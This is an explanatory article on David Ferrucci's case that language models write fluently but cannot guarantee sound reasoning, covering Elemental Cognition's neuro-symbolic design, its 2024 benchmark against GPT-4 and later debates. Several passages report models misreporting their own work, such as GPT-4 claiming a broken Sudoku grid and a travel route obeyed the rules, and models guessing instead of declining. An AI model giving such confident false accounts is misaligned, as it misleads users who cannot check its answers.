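# David Ferrucci on whether language models can reason reliably, 2023–2024

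## Ferrucci's argument that fluent language is not reliable reasoning

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist who led the IBM team behind Watson, the question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He joined the investment firm Bridgewater Associates in 2013 and founded the company Elemental Cognition in 2015, according to the profile that accompanies Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ferrucci argued that the language models behind such chatbots write fluently but cannot guarantee logically sound answers. He wanted them to serve as the interface to a formal reasoning program, which would do the reasoning.

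Those programs are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce an answer one piece of a word at a time. At each step, an LLM computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. When an LLM presents false or unsupported content as fact, people in the field call this a hallucination.

Elemental Cognition's product is built around a reasoning engine, a program that uses formal methods to derive answers from written rules. LLMs on either side of the engine handle the language, a design the company calls the LLM Sandwich. Such systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, are called neuro-symbolic. They suit constraint problems, where the answer must follow a list of rules, such as planning a timetable or a travel route. In a 2023 post on "Hybrid AI", Elemental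 Cognition lists insurance, investment management and healthcare among its markets.

Ferrucci therefore had a commercial interest in the argument. ForkLog's *IBM veteran secures $60m for new AI startup* reports that his company, Elemental Cognition, raised $59.95 million from 17 investors in 2023. On its home page, the company offers to "Fill the LLM reasoning void" and publishes an endorsement from an executive at Bridgewater, Ferrucci's former employer. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask which parts an outsider can check without the company's data.

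In December 2024 the Center for Global Enterprise launched the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, a non-profit research organization led by Ferrucci. His biography on the institute's website calls it his most recent venture and describes Elemental Cognition's work in the past tense. It is unclear whether the company still takes on customers in late 2026.

### From predicting words to separating language and logic

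Ferrucci made his case most fully in a three-part series on the company's blog. In the last part, he announced a forthcoming comparison with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That comparison appeared in *Beyond LLMs*, by Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues, dated February 12, 2024, so the series probably dates from around the start of that year.

The argument begins with how LLMs produce text. According to the "Hybrid AI" post, which carries no author's name, they mimic statistical word patterns and do not "logically analyze their responses as sensible or consistent". They predict and add words without separately checking whether a new sentence contradicts an earlier one. If a model writes that a flight is on Monday, later sentences will usually agree, because the model was trained on text by writers who rarely contradict themselves within a paragraph.

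In the second post of the series from Elemental Cognition, Ferrucci illustrates the ambiguity of natural language with the instruction "Take one dose bi-weekly", which a patient can read as twice a week or once every two weeks. People created formal languages, such as mathematics and programming languages, to remove this ambiguity. Each expression in them has one meaning, and a fixed procedure determines what follows from it. The first post, which Ferrucci's former IBM colleague Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes at length, advises readers to think of LLMs "as skilled writers and storytellers, not as reasoning experts".

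Ferrucci's appeal to ambiguity is probably the weakest step in his argument, at least as he states it. He writes that an LLM relies on natural language and so brings its ambiguity into its answers. Yet LLMs also write program code, and Elemental Cognition uses them to translate ordinary English into Cogent, its restricted form of English in which each sentence has one exact logical meaning, so reliance on natural language cannot be the whole problem. An LLM lacks a fixed procedure for reasoning, so even when it writes in a formal language, nothing ensures that each line follows from the lines before. The prescription also stays ambiguous for a reasoning engine until someone decides which reading to encode.

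Ferrucci's point that fluent answers can be wrong is easier to accept. He recounts meeting a client whose LLM answered customers' questions in excellent prose. Some answers were good, but others were wrong, and the model gave false justifications for the wrong ones. The customers did not know the subject and believed everything. Another unsigned post from Elemental Cognition gives an example that readers can check. The company asked ChatGPT for a round-the-world itinerary that entered and left each continent only once. ChatGPT produced a tidy route and stated that it met the rule, but the route entered both Europe and South America twice.

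According to the same post, LLMs work well for programmers drafting code and office workers drafting emails because these people can recognize and fix mistakes. The trouble starts when someone consults the model instead of an expert, because then nobody in the conversation can catch its mistakes.

Some business problems, such as planning a supply chain or building an investment portfolio, need long chains of exact reasoning in which one mistake spoils the result and may cost a great deal. For these problems, Ferrucci told Life Stories on April 25, 2024, engineers should build systems that "separate language, logic, and data", which in his view "get conflated in the LLMs". These systems would use language for the conversation and general-purpose problem solvers for the logic, and would keep the data traceable to their original sources. He compared this to how people work when they are careful.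 They weigh where information comes from, connect it to evidence and then reason on it mathematically, because they know that their own language and thinking can mislead them.

Ferrucci added that he held this view before LLMs existed in their present form. Older titles on Elemental Cognition's blog, such as *Can super-parrots ever achieve language understanding?*, partly support this. ChatGPT made the argument much easier to sell, but he did not invent it to compete with ChatGPT.

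Wladawsky-Berger supports the argument with neuroscience. He cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, who argue that language serves mainly for communication. In brain scans, the areas that process language are not active during tasks such as arithmetic and problem solving. He thinks Elemental Cognition's design follows human biology in separating language from reasoning. The parallel is suggestive, but the parts of the brain that solve problems are not formal reasoning engines either, and they make plenty of mistakes. Separating language from thought may be a good idea without being what makes an answer reliable.

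### Guarantee and accuracy

Ferrucci makes two different claims in these texts and switches between them without saying so. The first is that nothing in the construction of an LLM alone guarantees that its answers follow from the rules. The second is that an LLM alone will not become accurate enough for high-stakes work. The first claim concerns how a system is built, so no test score can settle it. If a model solves 300 test problems correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as one in a hundred by the usual statistical estimate, and it might get the next problem wrong. The second claim is a prediction that good enough results would refute.

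The post on round-the-world tickets makes the guarantee claim most directly. It concedes that a better-worded request might well fix the mistake about continents, but says "the problem isn't any one error" and calls the system "fundamentally hard to trust". Ferrucci reasons the same way in the second post of his series, where he answers an imagined objection that GPT sometimes gets the answer right. That "is precisely the point", he replies, because a method that is right only sometimes, with no way to know when, is unpredictable.

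But in the same post Ferrucci also predicts that LLMs will fall short. He writes that businesses now expect LLMs to solve complex problems and that LLMs alone "do not, and will not" live up to that, which he attributes strictly to "how they work". He repeats this nearly word for word in his signed summary of Elemental Cognition's report on its comparison with GPT-4. In both places he bases the prediction on the lack of any guarantee that an LLM's answer is right, but the prediction does not follow from that. Human experts offer no guarantee either, and Ferrucci grants that they might fail at flawless math and logic, yet clients hire them because they are right often enough. To conclude that LLMs will be wrong too often, he also needs a premise about their error rates.

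Ferrucci uses arithmetic to illustrate how errors accumulate in a chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result, then a chain of *n* steps comes out right with probability *pⁿ*. Ferrucci "charitably" sets *p* at 90%, which gives 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the starting figure. At 99% accuracy per step, twenty steps succeed 82% of the time, and at 99.9% they succeed 98% of the time. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches one later. Developers have since worked on getting models to catch their errors. From late 2024 onward, after Ferrucci had written his series, companies released reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models can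 go back and correct a step, so a single error no longer has to ruin the chain. The arithmetic therefore describes a weakness of models with a certain error rate and doesn't limit how reliable later models can be. It does support the guarantee claim a little, because a long enough chain will fail as long as *p* stays below 100% and nothing catches the errors.

The third post, from Elemental Cognition, contains the statement that later developments test most directly. Ferrucci lists four benefits of his design and says that three popular ways of improving an LLM "cannot achieve these benefits". They are fine-tuning, which means further training on examples from a particular field; retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has the model answer from documents that a search has fetched; and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its intermediate steps. Whether he is right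 depends on the benefit:

- *Provably correct answers.* This is the guarantee claim, and he is right. Fine-tuning shifts the model's probabilities, RAG gives it better material, and chain-of-thought prompting makes it show some work. None of them adds a procedure that rules out a false step.
- *Total transparency.* Here too he has a good case, since the steps a model writes down need not be the ones that produced its answer. A reasoning engine can list the rules it applied.
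- *Reliable problem-solving*, with "the optimal decision every time". Read strictly, "every time" asks for a guarantee again. Read as a businessperson would probably read it, it concerns how often the system succeeds, and that is open to testing.
- *Low running costs.* Ferrucci says that the engine can run on a phone with 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory. That is an engineering comparison, and it changes with the price of computing.

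He is also less absolute elsewhere. In the second post, he says the same techniques are not "always enough", and according to the paper on the GPT-4 comparison, prompting could improve results "to a certain extent". His colleague Erdem Özcan, a co-author of that paper, made a much weaker claim than "will not" in Earley AI Podcast's *The Future of Neurosymbolic AI with Erdem Özcan*, where he said it would be "very challenging" for an LLM to be a reliable assistant alone.

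The company's texts set two different standards for accuracy. In the second post in the series, the company calls for outcomes that are "100% accurate", a standard that only a guarantee could meet. In the post on round-the-world tickets, it wants computers to be "at least as reliably correct as human experts", which an LLM might one day achieve without a guarantee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, rejects the human standard in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM. He writes that people sometimes forget to carry the one in arithmetic, but that this is no excuse for a machine. He is surely right about arithmetic, where a pocket calculator does better, but his view is less obviously right for jobs that fallible people do now and no calculator can do.

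Ferrucci describes the reasoning engine's answers as derived from true expressions "ultimately grounded in known facts", so its guarantee depends on the rules being correct. The proof shows only that the answer follows from those rules. If someone has entered "bi-weekly" as twice a week when the doctor meant every two weeks, the engine will apply the wrong rule, even though its logic is valid.

### Do LLMs only mimic word patterns?

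One objection to Ferrucci's first step is that a model may have to build an internal picture of what a text is about in order to predict it well. If so, "statistical word patterns" understates what the model does. The best-known evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

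The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* counters with evidence that models can predict sequences remarkably well while learning many idiosyncratic shortcuts instead of the world behind the sequences. Othello-GPT itself uses some rules that do not hold for the game in general. Perhaps both descriptions are partly true, and the model has a real internal representation of the board but updates it using shortcuts.

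If models do form structured internal representations, then "how they work" is a poor reason to expect them to stay bad at reasoning, and Ferrucci's prediction that they will loses much of its support. His claim that nothing guarantees their reasoning is correct is unaffected, because an internal board that is right in nearly every position could still be wrong in the next one.

### How often models guess in late 2026

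Outsiders now regularly measure the confident errors Ferrucci complained about. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

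These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives a wrong answer to 10% of all questions. Ferrucci's client would still recognize the problem, because two of the leading models guess wrongly, instead of declining to answer, on at least half of the questions they can't answer correctly. All four are language models, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. How often a model guesses therefore seems to depend a good deal on how its makers train and set it up, which counts against the idea that the fault lies strictly in how LLMs work. However, none of the four rates is zero, which is enough to support the guarantee claim.

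Watson had to pass a similar test, because *Jeopardy!* deducts money for a wrong answer and the system had to judge when not to answer. Ferrucci told Life Stories that question-answering systems were then right about 35% of the time, while winning required at least 75% accuracy and accurate estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. Even then, he put the chance of losing the televised match at 25 to 30%. He was willing to build a system without guarantees when a mistake could only lose a game, which suggests that his later demand for proof applies to certain kinds of tasks rather than to all AI.

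The rates are weak evidence of how well LLMs reason from given rules. The paper on the GPT-4 comparison tries to connect the two by arguing that LLMs would not contradict themselves or make things up if they reasoned well and had a good internal model of truth. But an LLM could reason well without a good internal model of truth. OpenAI's models appear to do so, since in October 2026, weeks before the 59% figure, the company published a computer-checked proof that they had found of a major conjecture in mathematical analysis.

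### Others who argued the same

Other researchers made similar arguments in 2023. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described LLMs as "giant non-veridical memories", meaning that they reconstruct plausible content without preserving it exactly. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he wrote that nothing in their training suggested they could do principled reasoning. He would let the model propose plans and have an outside program check them, whereas Ferrucci has the reasoning engine find the plan. Konstantine Arkoudas tried GPT-4 on 21 varied problems for his paper *GPT-4 Can't Reason* and concluded that, despite flashes of brilliance, it could not reason at all. His conclusion concerns only one model's performance, but it is stronger than the claim that a model's reasoning is not guaranteed to be sound. Hammond and Leake (2023) came closest to Ferrucci's starting point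 when they called language models engines for fluency, not repositories of fact.

Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI have more recently tended to concede more about what LLMs can do. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs* calls current models remarkably capable but "inconsistently correct", able to solve hard math problems and then fail at trivial logic. This version of the argument rests on not knowing which easy problems LLMs will miss, so it no longer needs the prediction that they cannot solve hard ones.

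Ferrucci does not seem to have publicly withdrawn or renewed his prediction in 2025 or 2026. The mission statement in the Center for Global Enterprise's *Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI* still uses his 2024 vocabulary, promising AI that is "trustworthy, transparent, and reliable", and the institute's biography still associates him with combining LLMs and formal methods. Both are consistent with believing only the guarantee claim and not the prediction.

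## How the LLM Sandwich divides the work

On Elemental Cognition's platform, a developer writes down the rules of a business once, and many users then ask their own questions. An LLM translates both the rules and the questions from ordinary English for the reasoning engine, which uses the rules to work out the answers.

### Writing the rules in Cogent

Suppose a developer is building software to plan nurses' shifts at a hospital. The developer types the hospital's rules into a chat tool in free-form English, and an LLM rewrites them in Cogent. Özcan told the Earley AI Podcast that this step resembles asking a coding assistant for Python, except that the output is also English. The developer can compare the Cogent version with the original wording, then accept or edit it.

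Cogent belongs to an older family of controlled natural languages. Schwitter (2014), in *Controlled Natural Language Processing as Answer Set Programming*, defines these as subsets of natural languages whose grammars and vocabularies are restricted to remove ambiguity, so that a computer can reason with the sentences. *Knowledge Authoring with Factual English, Rules, and Actions* (2024), a dissertation, explains that people want such languages because putting human knowledge into logical form takes well-trained experts, who are scarce, and because software that converts unrestricted English into logic has had rather low accuracy. Elemental Cognition relies on an LLM for much of that conversion, but a person can check the Cogent text before any of it runs.

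A Cogent document starts by defining the things its rules are about. In Özcan's spoken version of the nurse example, the author declares that "nurse" and "shift" are concepts and that a nurse may work on a shift, then tells the system to decide who works when. Rules follow, such as a limit of two shifts a day or a minimum number of nurses in each department. The author can also attach penalties, which the engine uses to choose among valid schedules. Leaving a department short of staff might carry a much larger penalty than refusing someone a vacation.

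A compiler then converts the document into logic. According to Chu-Carroll and colleagues, the compiler detects and corrects errors and reports the inferences it needs to complete the author's meaning. Authors can declare types and relationships to keep the compiler from inferring them wrongly. Each Cogent sentence has one exact meaning, but the compiler may still fill in something the author left out, and the author has to check that it did so correctly.

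### How the engine finds a schedule

The reasoning engine uses answer set programming (ASP), a way of writing rules as logic so that a solver can find every solution that satisfies them. Elemental Cognition built the engine on Clasp, an open-source ASP solver. In a post on the Elemental Cognition blog, Ferrucci lists other methods that the engine combines, including linear programming and truth maintenance, which tracks the facts each conclusion depends on.

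An invented example, far smaller than any real hospital's schedule, shows the principle. Ana and Ben must cover one day shift and one night shift. Each shift needs exactly one nurse, nobody may work both shifts, and Ana cannot work nights. In standard ASP notation, which may differ from the company's internal format, the problem looks like this:

```
nurse(ana). nurse(ben).
shift(day). shift(night).
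1 {works(N,S) : nurse(N)} 1 :- shift(S).
:- works(N,day), works(N,night).
:- works(ana,night).
```

The first two lines state facts. The third makes the solver pick exactly one nurse for every shift. A line that begins with `:-` bans whatever follows, so the fourth line forbids double shifts and the fifth keeps Ana off nights.

The third line alone allows four assignments, since either nurse could take either shift. The ban on double shifts removes two of them, and the ban on Ana working nights removes another, which leaves Ana on days and Ben on nights. The solver can find this without listing all four. Ana cannot take the night shift, so Ben must, and because he cannot work both, Ana takes the day shift.

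In larger problems such deductions run out, and the solver has to guess. When a guess leads to a contradiction, Clasp identifies the choices that caused it and records that combination so it won't try it again. This matters because the number of possible assignments grows very fast. Ten nurses and thirty shifts that need one nurse each already give 10³⁰ assignments, too many for any computer to check one at a time.

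If Ben cannot work nights either, no schedule is possible, and the engine identifies the three conditions that conflict: the night shift needs a nurse, Ana cannot work it, and Ben cannot work it. Dropping any one of them would make a schedule possible again, so the manager knows which conditions to reconsider. The company's travel-booking product uses the same ability to show customers which fare rule their trip breaks.

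Unlike a ban, a preference in ASP begins with `:~` and carries a penalty, and the solver looks for the valid schedule with the lowest total penalty. If Ben cannot work nights and Ana would prefer not to, the best schedule puts Ana on nights, because assigning Ben would break a rule.

| Rules about nights | Ana on days, Ben on nights | Ben on days, Ana on nights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Valid |
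| Ana cannot work them | Valid | Invalid |
| Neither can work them | Invalid | Invalid |
| Ben cannot, Ana prefers not to | Invalid | Valid, at a cost |

### From a user's request to an answer

Once the Cogent document is ready, the platform generates a set of commands (an application programming interface, or API) that other software can send to the engine. These commands add or remove facts, query what the engine holds, or request the best solution. A second LLM layer translates between the user and these commands. If a manager types that Ben is away on Tuesday night and asks who can cover, the LLM has to produce one command to record Ben's absence and another to request a new schedule. The engine then computes the schedule, and the LLM puts the result into words.

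Chu-Carroll and colleagues write that this layer "works with high reliability for straightforward user requests". They give no figure for "high" and do not define "straightforward". The message about Ben is presumably straightforward. But a manager might write that Ana has done enough nights lately. That could be a ban, a preference or just a remark, and the engine will reason from whichever interpretation the LLM passes on. Elemental Cognition acknowledges in its benchmark report that it relies "heavily" on LLMs both to capture rules and to convert what users type.

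Developers can avoid part of the risk by also offering the same commands through ordinary forms and menus. A manager can then tick a box marked "unavailable" without a language model having to interpret anything.

Özcan suggested thinking of the engine as a very capable tool that the LLM uses, much as a chatbot might use a search engine. In March 2024 he called such tools one of the most promising approaches he was seeing, but said developers were combining them with LLMs in a very ad hoc way. In the LLM Sandwich, the division of labor is fixed, so the model can't answer a question alone even if it looks easy.

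### What "provably correct" covers

In the earlier example, Ben cannot work nights and Ana would rather avoid them. The LLM could turn Ana's preference into a ban when it writes the Cogent document, and the developer could accept the sentence. The engine would then correctly prove that the encoded problem has no schedule, even though the hospital's real problem has one, with Ana on nights and Ben on days. The manager might then pay for an agency nurse the hospital did not need.

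As with the "bi-weekly" prescription, "provably correct" applies only to the step from the encoded rules to the answer, and even that assumes that the compiler and solver work as designed. The second LLM layer may also misread the manager's request. Chu-Carroll and colleagues go too far when they write that, because a Cogent specification is unambiguous, their solution is "guaranteed to produce correct, optimal answers". An unambiguous specification can still contain a false rule, such as "Ana cannot work nights".

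A mistake like this can go unnoticed for a long time because the ban and the preference lead to the same schedule as long as Ben can work nights. A missing rule may be more dangerous than a mistaken one. If the developer forgets to forbid double shifts, the engine may put Ben on both the day and night shifts and prove that this satisfies every rule it has. Someone will probably ask why if the engine reports that no schedule exists, but people are less likely to question a finished schedule.

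The company's main safeguard is that people can read the rules. In ASP, the opening of a ban differs from that of a preference by only one character, and few hospital managers would notice the difference. In a restricted form of English, a head nurse who knows Ana has a fair chance of catching the error. The compiler's diagnostics help less, because they check for errors and inconsistencies, and the false ban is consistent with the other rules. The engine's report of the clash might help more, since it would list Ana's ban, and the manager might remember that Ana never asked for one.

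Elemental Cognition also advertises that anyone can test and fine-tune the rules. A hospital could, for instance, run last year's schedules through the engine and investigate each one it rejects. If Ana worked a night last year, this test would expose the mistake.

All of this assumes that people handle restricted English well, but some evidence suggests that writing it is harder than it looks. *CNL2ASP* (Caruso, Dodaro and colleagues, 2023) presents a different controlled language for ASP, in which bans begin with "It is prohibited" and preferences with "It is preferred". In a small test, ten doctoral students and researchers each wrote four rules for assigning people to teams. The five who wrote in ASP got 11 of their 20 rules right, while the five who wrote in the controlled English got 3 of 20 right. No one in the controlled English group correctly expressed the one preference, to put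 friends on the same team if possible.

The comparison between the groups is unfair. Nobody had training in the controlled English, while most of the participants had studied ASP, and the ASP group contained more experts. Still, the two people in the English group who worked with ASP every day got only 2 of their 8 rules right. The test is weak evidence about Cogent itself, because people writing in Cogent have an LLM to draft for them and would presumably learn the language first. It does suggest that a formal language isn't easy to write just because it looks like English, and that people are likely to make mistakes when distinguishing a rule from a preference.

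### The benefits and what they cost

The design has some advantages, including repeatability, even though its guarantee is narrower than the marketing suggests. Chu-Carroll and colleagues report that their systems always give the same logical output for the same input, although they observed this informally and did not test it systematically. One would expect this consistency from the engine but not necessarily from the LLM layers, because a model might translate the same sentence differently on two occasions and so give the engine two different problems.

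Ferrucci also writes that the LLMs, the formal rules and the engine can be trained together through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by rewarding good results. But the same post says the engine is general-purpose and not fine-tuned to the problem, so it is unclear what this training would change. If it changed the rules, someone would have to review them again.

The traceable reasons are a stronger point. The engine can produce a full graph of its reasoning for a valid solution and identify the broken rules for an invalid one. In the example with one ban, the graph would lead from Ana's ban to Ben's night shift and then to Ana's day shift. If Ben asks why he is working the night, the manager can give him the actual reason, and he can dispute it.

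Running costs should be low because no LLM does the reasoning, although the LLMs that interact with users still cost something. How long the engine takes depends on the problem. Caruso and colleagues tested their tool on a year-long nurse schedule, using a solver from the same family as the engine on a desktop processor. Their rules in controlled English took about 1.5 to 2 times as long to solve as an earlier version written directly in ASP by experts, and the hardest case took around ten minutes. On a robot-arm problem, the rules from controlled English were sometimes faster than the experts' version. Ten minutes is acceptable for a yearly schedule but far too long for a customer waiting in a chat window.

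Chu-Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM Sandwich takes more upfront work to develop than simply prompting an LLM. A manager could paste the hospital's staffing policy into a chatbot and get a schedule within minutes, though it might be wrong. With Cogent, someone has to state every rule, fix the problems the compiler reports and test the result. Confluent, a supplier to Elemental Cognition, says in its blog post *How Data Streaming Powers an AI Platform* that the rules behind the travel-booking tool run to roughly a dozen pages.

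Elemental Cognition looks better when compared with a custom planning system. Building one takes specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, and many businesses cannot afford them. Özcan recalled a partner saying that Cogent brings this "PhD level skill" to business analysts. That may be optimistic, because although Elemental Cognition tells customers on its home page to "Skip coding entirely", according to the paper the writing assistant is a tool for developers and work continues on making the platform accessible to others. When the podcast's host asked about the learning curve, Özcan described the tools but did not estimate how long they take to learn. Other researchers have had LLMs help write the logic programs themselves, which could lower the cost.

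### Questions that are hard to write as rules

According to Confluent's post, this approach suits problems with clear right and wrong answers, many intertwined rules, and trade-offs over resources. Nurse scheduling fits that description well, except when the schedule has to be fair, because "fair" can mean different things. The hospital problem that Caruso and colleagues encoded defines fairness by the number of nights worked. Each nurse must work between 58 and 61 nights a year, ideally 60. That definition is reasonable, and a solver can optimize it, but it treats a night shift as equally hard for everyone, when it might be harder for a nurse with a newborn baby. Cogent requires the hospital to choose one meaning of "fair", and the engine cannot check whether the hospital chose a good one.

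Uncertain facts are a separate difficulty because standard ASP treats a statement as true or false. It cannot predict how many patients will arrive on Saturday night, so someone has to supply a forecast, and the quality of the schedule depends on the forecast's accuracy.

The method is even harder to apply to some judgments, because nobody can list everything that bears on them. A head nurse deciding whether Ben is ready to run a ward alone may consider how he handled a bad night last month, how colleagues respond to him and many things she would struggle to put into words. The hospital could replace her judgment with a rule requiring two years of experience. The engine could then prove whether Ben meets the rule, but the head nurse would still have to decide whether he is ready.

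## The 2024 test against GPT-4 on planning problems

Before the formal test, Chu-Carroll and colleagues tried GPT-4 on two ordinary puzzles. The first was to produce a valid 16×16 Sudoku grid, in which no symbol may appear twice in a row, column or block. GPT-4 explained the rules correctly, but its grid broke them. It wrote that the first column contained every symbol exactly once, but the column held only 0, 4, 8 and C, each several times. The second puzzle was a *New York Times* Spelling Bee, which asked for words of four or more letters that contained N and otherwise used only A, I, O, P, R and D. GPT-4's list included "road", which has no N, and it called the possibilities endless. When the user objected, it replied that there were still thousands of words.

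These are single conversations, so they only illustrate the problem. The Sudoku answer is more worrying because GPT-4 defended its grid with a false description, and a reader who trusted the explanation would not have checked the column. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same combination on harder puzzles, where models described the rules correctly and then produced Sudoku grids with duplicates.

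### The three tasks

The formal test used three applications that Elemental Cognition had built for customers:

- *Staffing projects (87 cases).* The system assigns employees to projects so that all the work finishes as early as possible. The researchers drew random combinations from a set of 20 projects and 10 employees and removed those with no solution.
- *Ordering cities (137 cases).* The airline alliance oneworld sells round-the-world tickets with strict rules about the order of regions. The researchers took itineraries from the logs of the company's booking system, kept the home city and shuffled the rest. The best plan is the shortest valid route.
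- *Planning degrees (40 cases).* The researchers took a valid transcript for each of eight business majors at an unnamed university and deleted the last one to five semesters. The best plan finishes in the fewest semesters and leaves the most electives open.

For each task, developers had written the rules beforehand in a Cogent document for the company's system. The system received each case as a request in English, and its reasoning engine computed the plan. GPT-4 received the business rules and its instructions in a system prompt, the standing text a developer places before a user's message. The paper mentions no code tool or solver for GPT-4, so the model apparently had to work out every plan in text.

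In a second experiment, both systems received invalid plans that GPT-4 had produced in the first. They had to decide whether each plan was valid and, if not, fix it with as few changes as possible. The company's systems scored 100% on every measure in both experiments. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| GPT-4's results | Staffing projects | Ordering cities | Planning degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans, all cases | 46% | 77% | 10% |
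| Optimal plans, all cases | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Valid plans, hardest fifth | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Optimal plans, hardest fifth | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Invalid plans shown to it | 47 | 20 | 36 |
| Detected as invalid | 2% | 75% | 42% |
| Repaired, of those detected | 0% | 47% | 7% |

### How the published 32% arises

Elemental Cognition published a single accuracy figure for GPT-4, which "starts" at 32% and drops to 12% as problems get harder. Optimal plans earn full credit, and valid but suboptimal plans earn half. On staffing, 46% of GPT-4's plans were valid and none was optimal, so it scores 23%. It scores 64% on travel and 10% on degrees by the same rule, and the unweighted average of the three scores is 32%. The same calculation for the hardest fifth of problems gives 13%, compared with the published 12%.

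A plain average of the three task scores gives the 40 degree-planning cases as much weight as the 137 travel-planning cases. If every case counted equally, GPT-4 would score about 42%. Both averages are valid, but the headline number depends heavily on how the company weighted the tasks. The word "starts" is also misleading. The 32% covers all cases, including the hardest, so the fall from the easiest problems to the hardest must be steeper than the published figures suggest.

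The paper's "20% most complex" cannot mean a fifth of the cases on every task. On staffing, GPT-4's reported rate of valid plans was 11% for the "80% most complex" and 46% for all cases. If the "80% most complex" were 80% of the 87 cases, GPT-4 would have solved about 8 of the hardest 70, and even solving all of the other 17 would bring the total to only 25, or 29%. The cut-offs may instead divide the range of difficulty, with many cases at the easy end, where there were only two projects to staff. The degree task avoids this problem because it has exactly eight cases for each number of missing semesters. Its rates imply that GPT-4 failed six of eight cases even with a single semester left to plan.

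The published detection rate of 40% and repair rate of 18% are also unweighted averages across the three tasks, and the repair rate is based on very few plans. The percentages imply that GPT-4 detected 1 invalid staffing plan, 15 travel plans and 15 degree plans. The researchers counted repairs only among those 31, and GPT-4 fixed seven travel plans and one degree plan. The 0% repair rate for staffing, which makes up a third of the average, comes from one plan. The company's report says that GPT-4 can repair invalid plans "in 18% of cases", but it repaired only 8 of the 103 it was given, or 8%. When it correctly rejected a travel plan, it usually identified the wrong rule as broken.

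### Weaknesses in the design

The company tested its product on problems the product was built to solve, and the travel cases came from the product's logs. Ferrucci anticipated some suspicion, writing in the company's report that "Claims of 100% performance always raise eyebrows". The 100% is not very surprising, because developers had already encoded the rules, and a working solver with the right rules should find the right plan. The LLM layer's performance is more informative, since it apparently translated all 264 planning requests without a harmful mistake. That is encouraging, although the researchers generated these requests from structured data, and customers probably write less tidily.

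GPT-4 might have done better with different prompts. In a footnote, the researchers report that its share of valid routes rose from 77% to 84% when they replaced the travel rules in its prompt with a simple instruction to group cities on the same continent, though writing that instruction required knowing the shortcut. They report no such experiment for the other two tasks. GPT-4 succeeded only 10% of the time on the degree-planning task, so a better prompt would have needed to make a much larger difference there.

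A more basic flaw in the detection test is that every plan in it was invalid, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The test does not show how often either system would reject a valid plan, such as a student's workable timetable. It also does not show whether GPT-4 can recognize an impossible request, because the researchers removed unsolvable staffing cases and built the other cases from real itineraries and valid transcripts.

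A 77% valid rate on 137 travel cases implies about 32 failures, but the repair set has only 20 travel plans, and the paper does not explain the difference. It defines an optimal plan for each task but does not say how the researchers checked that no better plan existed. If they used the company's own engine as the reference, its perfect score for optimality would follow automatically. They call GPT-4 "highly non-deterministic" but did not measure repeatability, so it might have scored differently on a second run.

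An outsider would struggle to repeat the test exactly because the paper does not name the university or the staffing customer and does not include the full rules or prompts.

The authors acknowledge that their platform specializes in such problems while GPT-4 handles a far wider range of tasks, and that they measured only GPT-4's performance at the time. They also say that the travel test left out dates and flights, where the real complexity lies, and that the staffing system was a prototype. They expected LLMs to keep improving but believed that "fundamental limitations" would remain. Elemental Cognition's press release was less restrained and quoted Ferrucci as calling the research "a significant milestone in AI".

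The test is decent evidence that GPT-4, prompted in this way, planned staffing and degrees poorly. It cannot establish that the limitations are fundamental, because it includes only one model. Testing later models is a better way to find out whether they are.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had such limits too. They gave models four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models handled small stacks, but their accuracy fell to near zero at around eight or nine disks, or a few hundred moves. Giving them the algorithm made little difference.

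In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Most models failed much earlier on this puzzle, at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in the work of Apple's researchers, who had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of Hanoi moves short to save space. Several models did very well when asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for a strong statistical result.

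The reply also took issue with arithmetic like Ferrucci's on accumulating errors, because it assumes that models cannot recognize and adapt to their limits.

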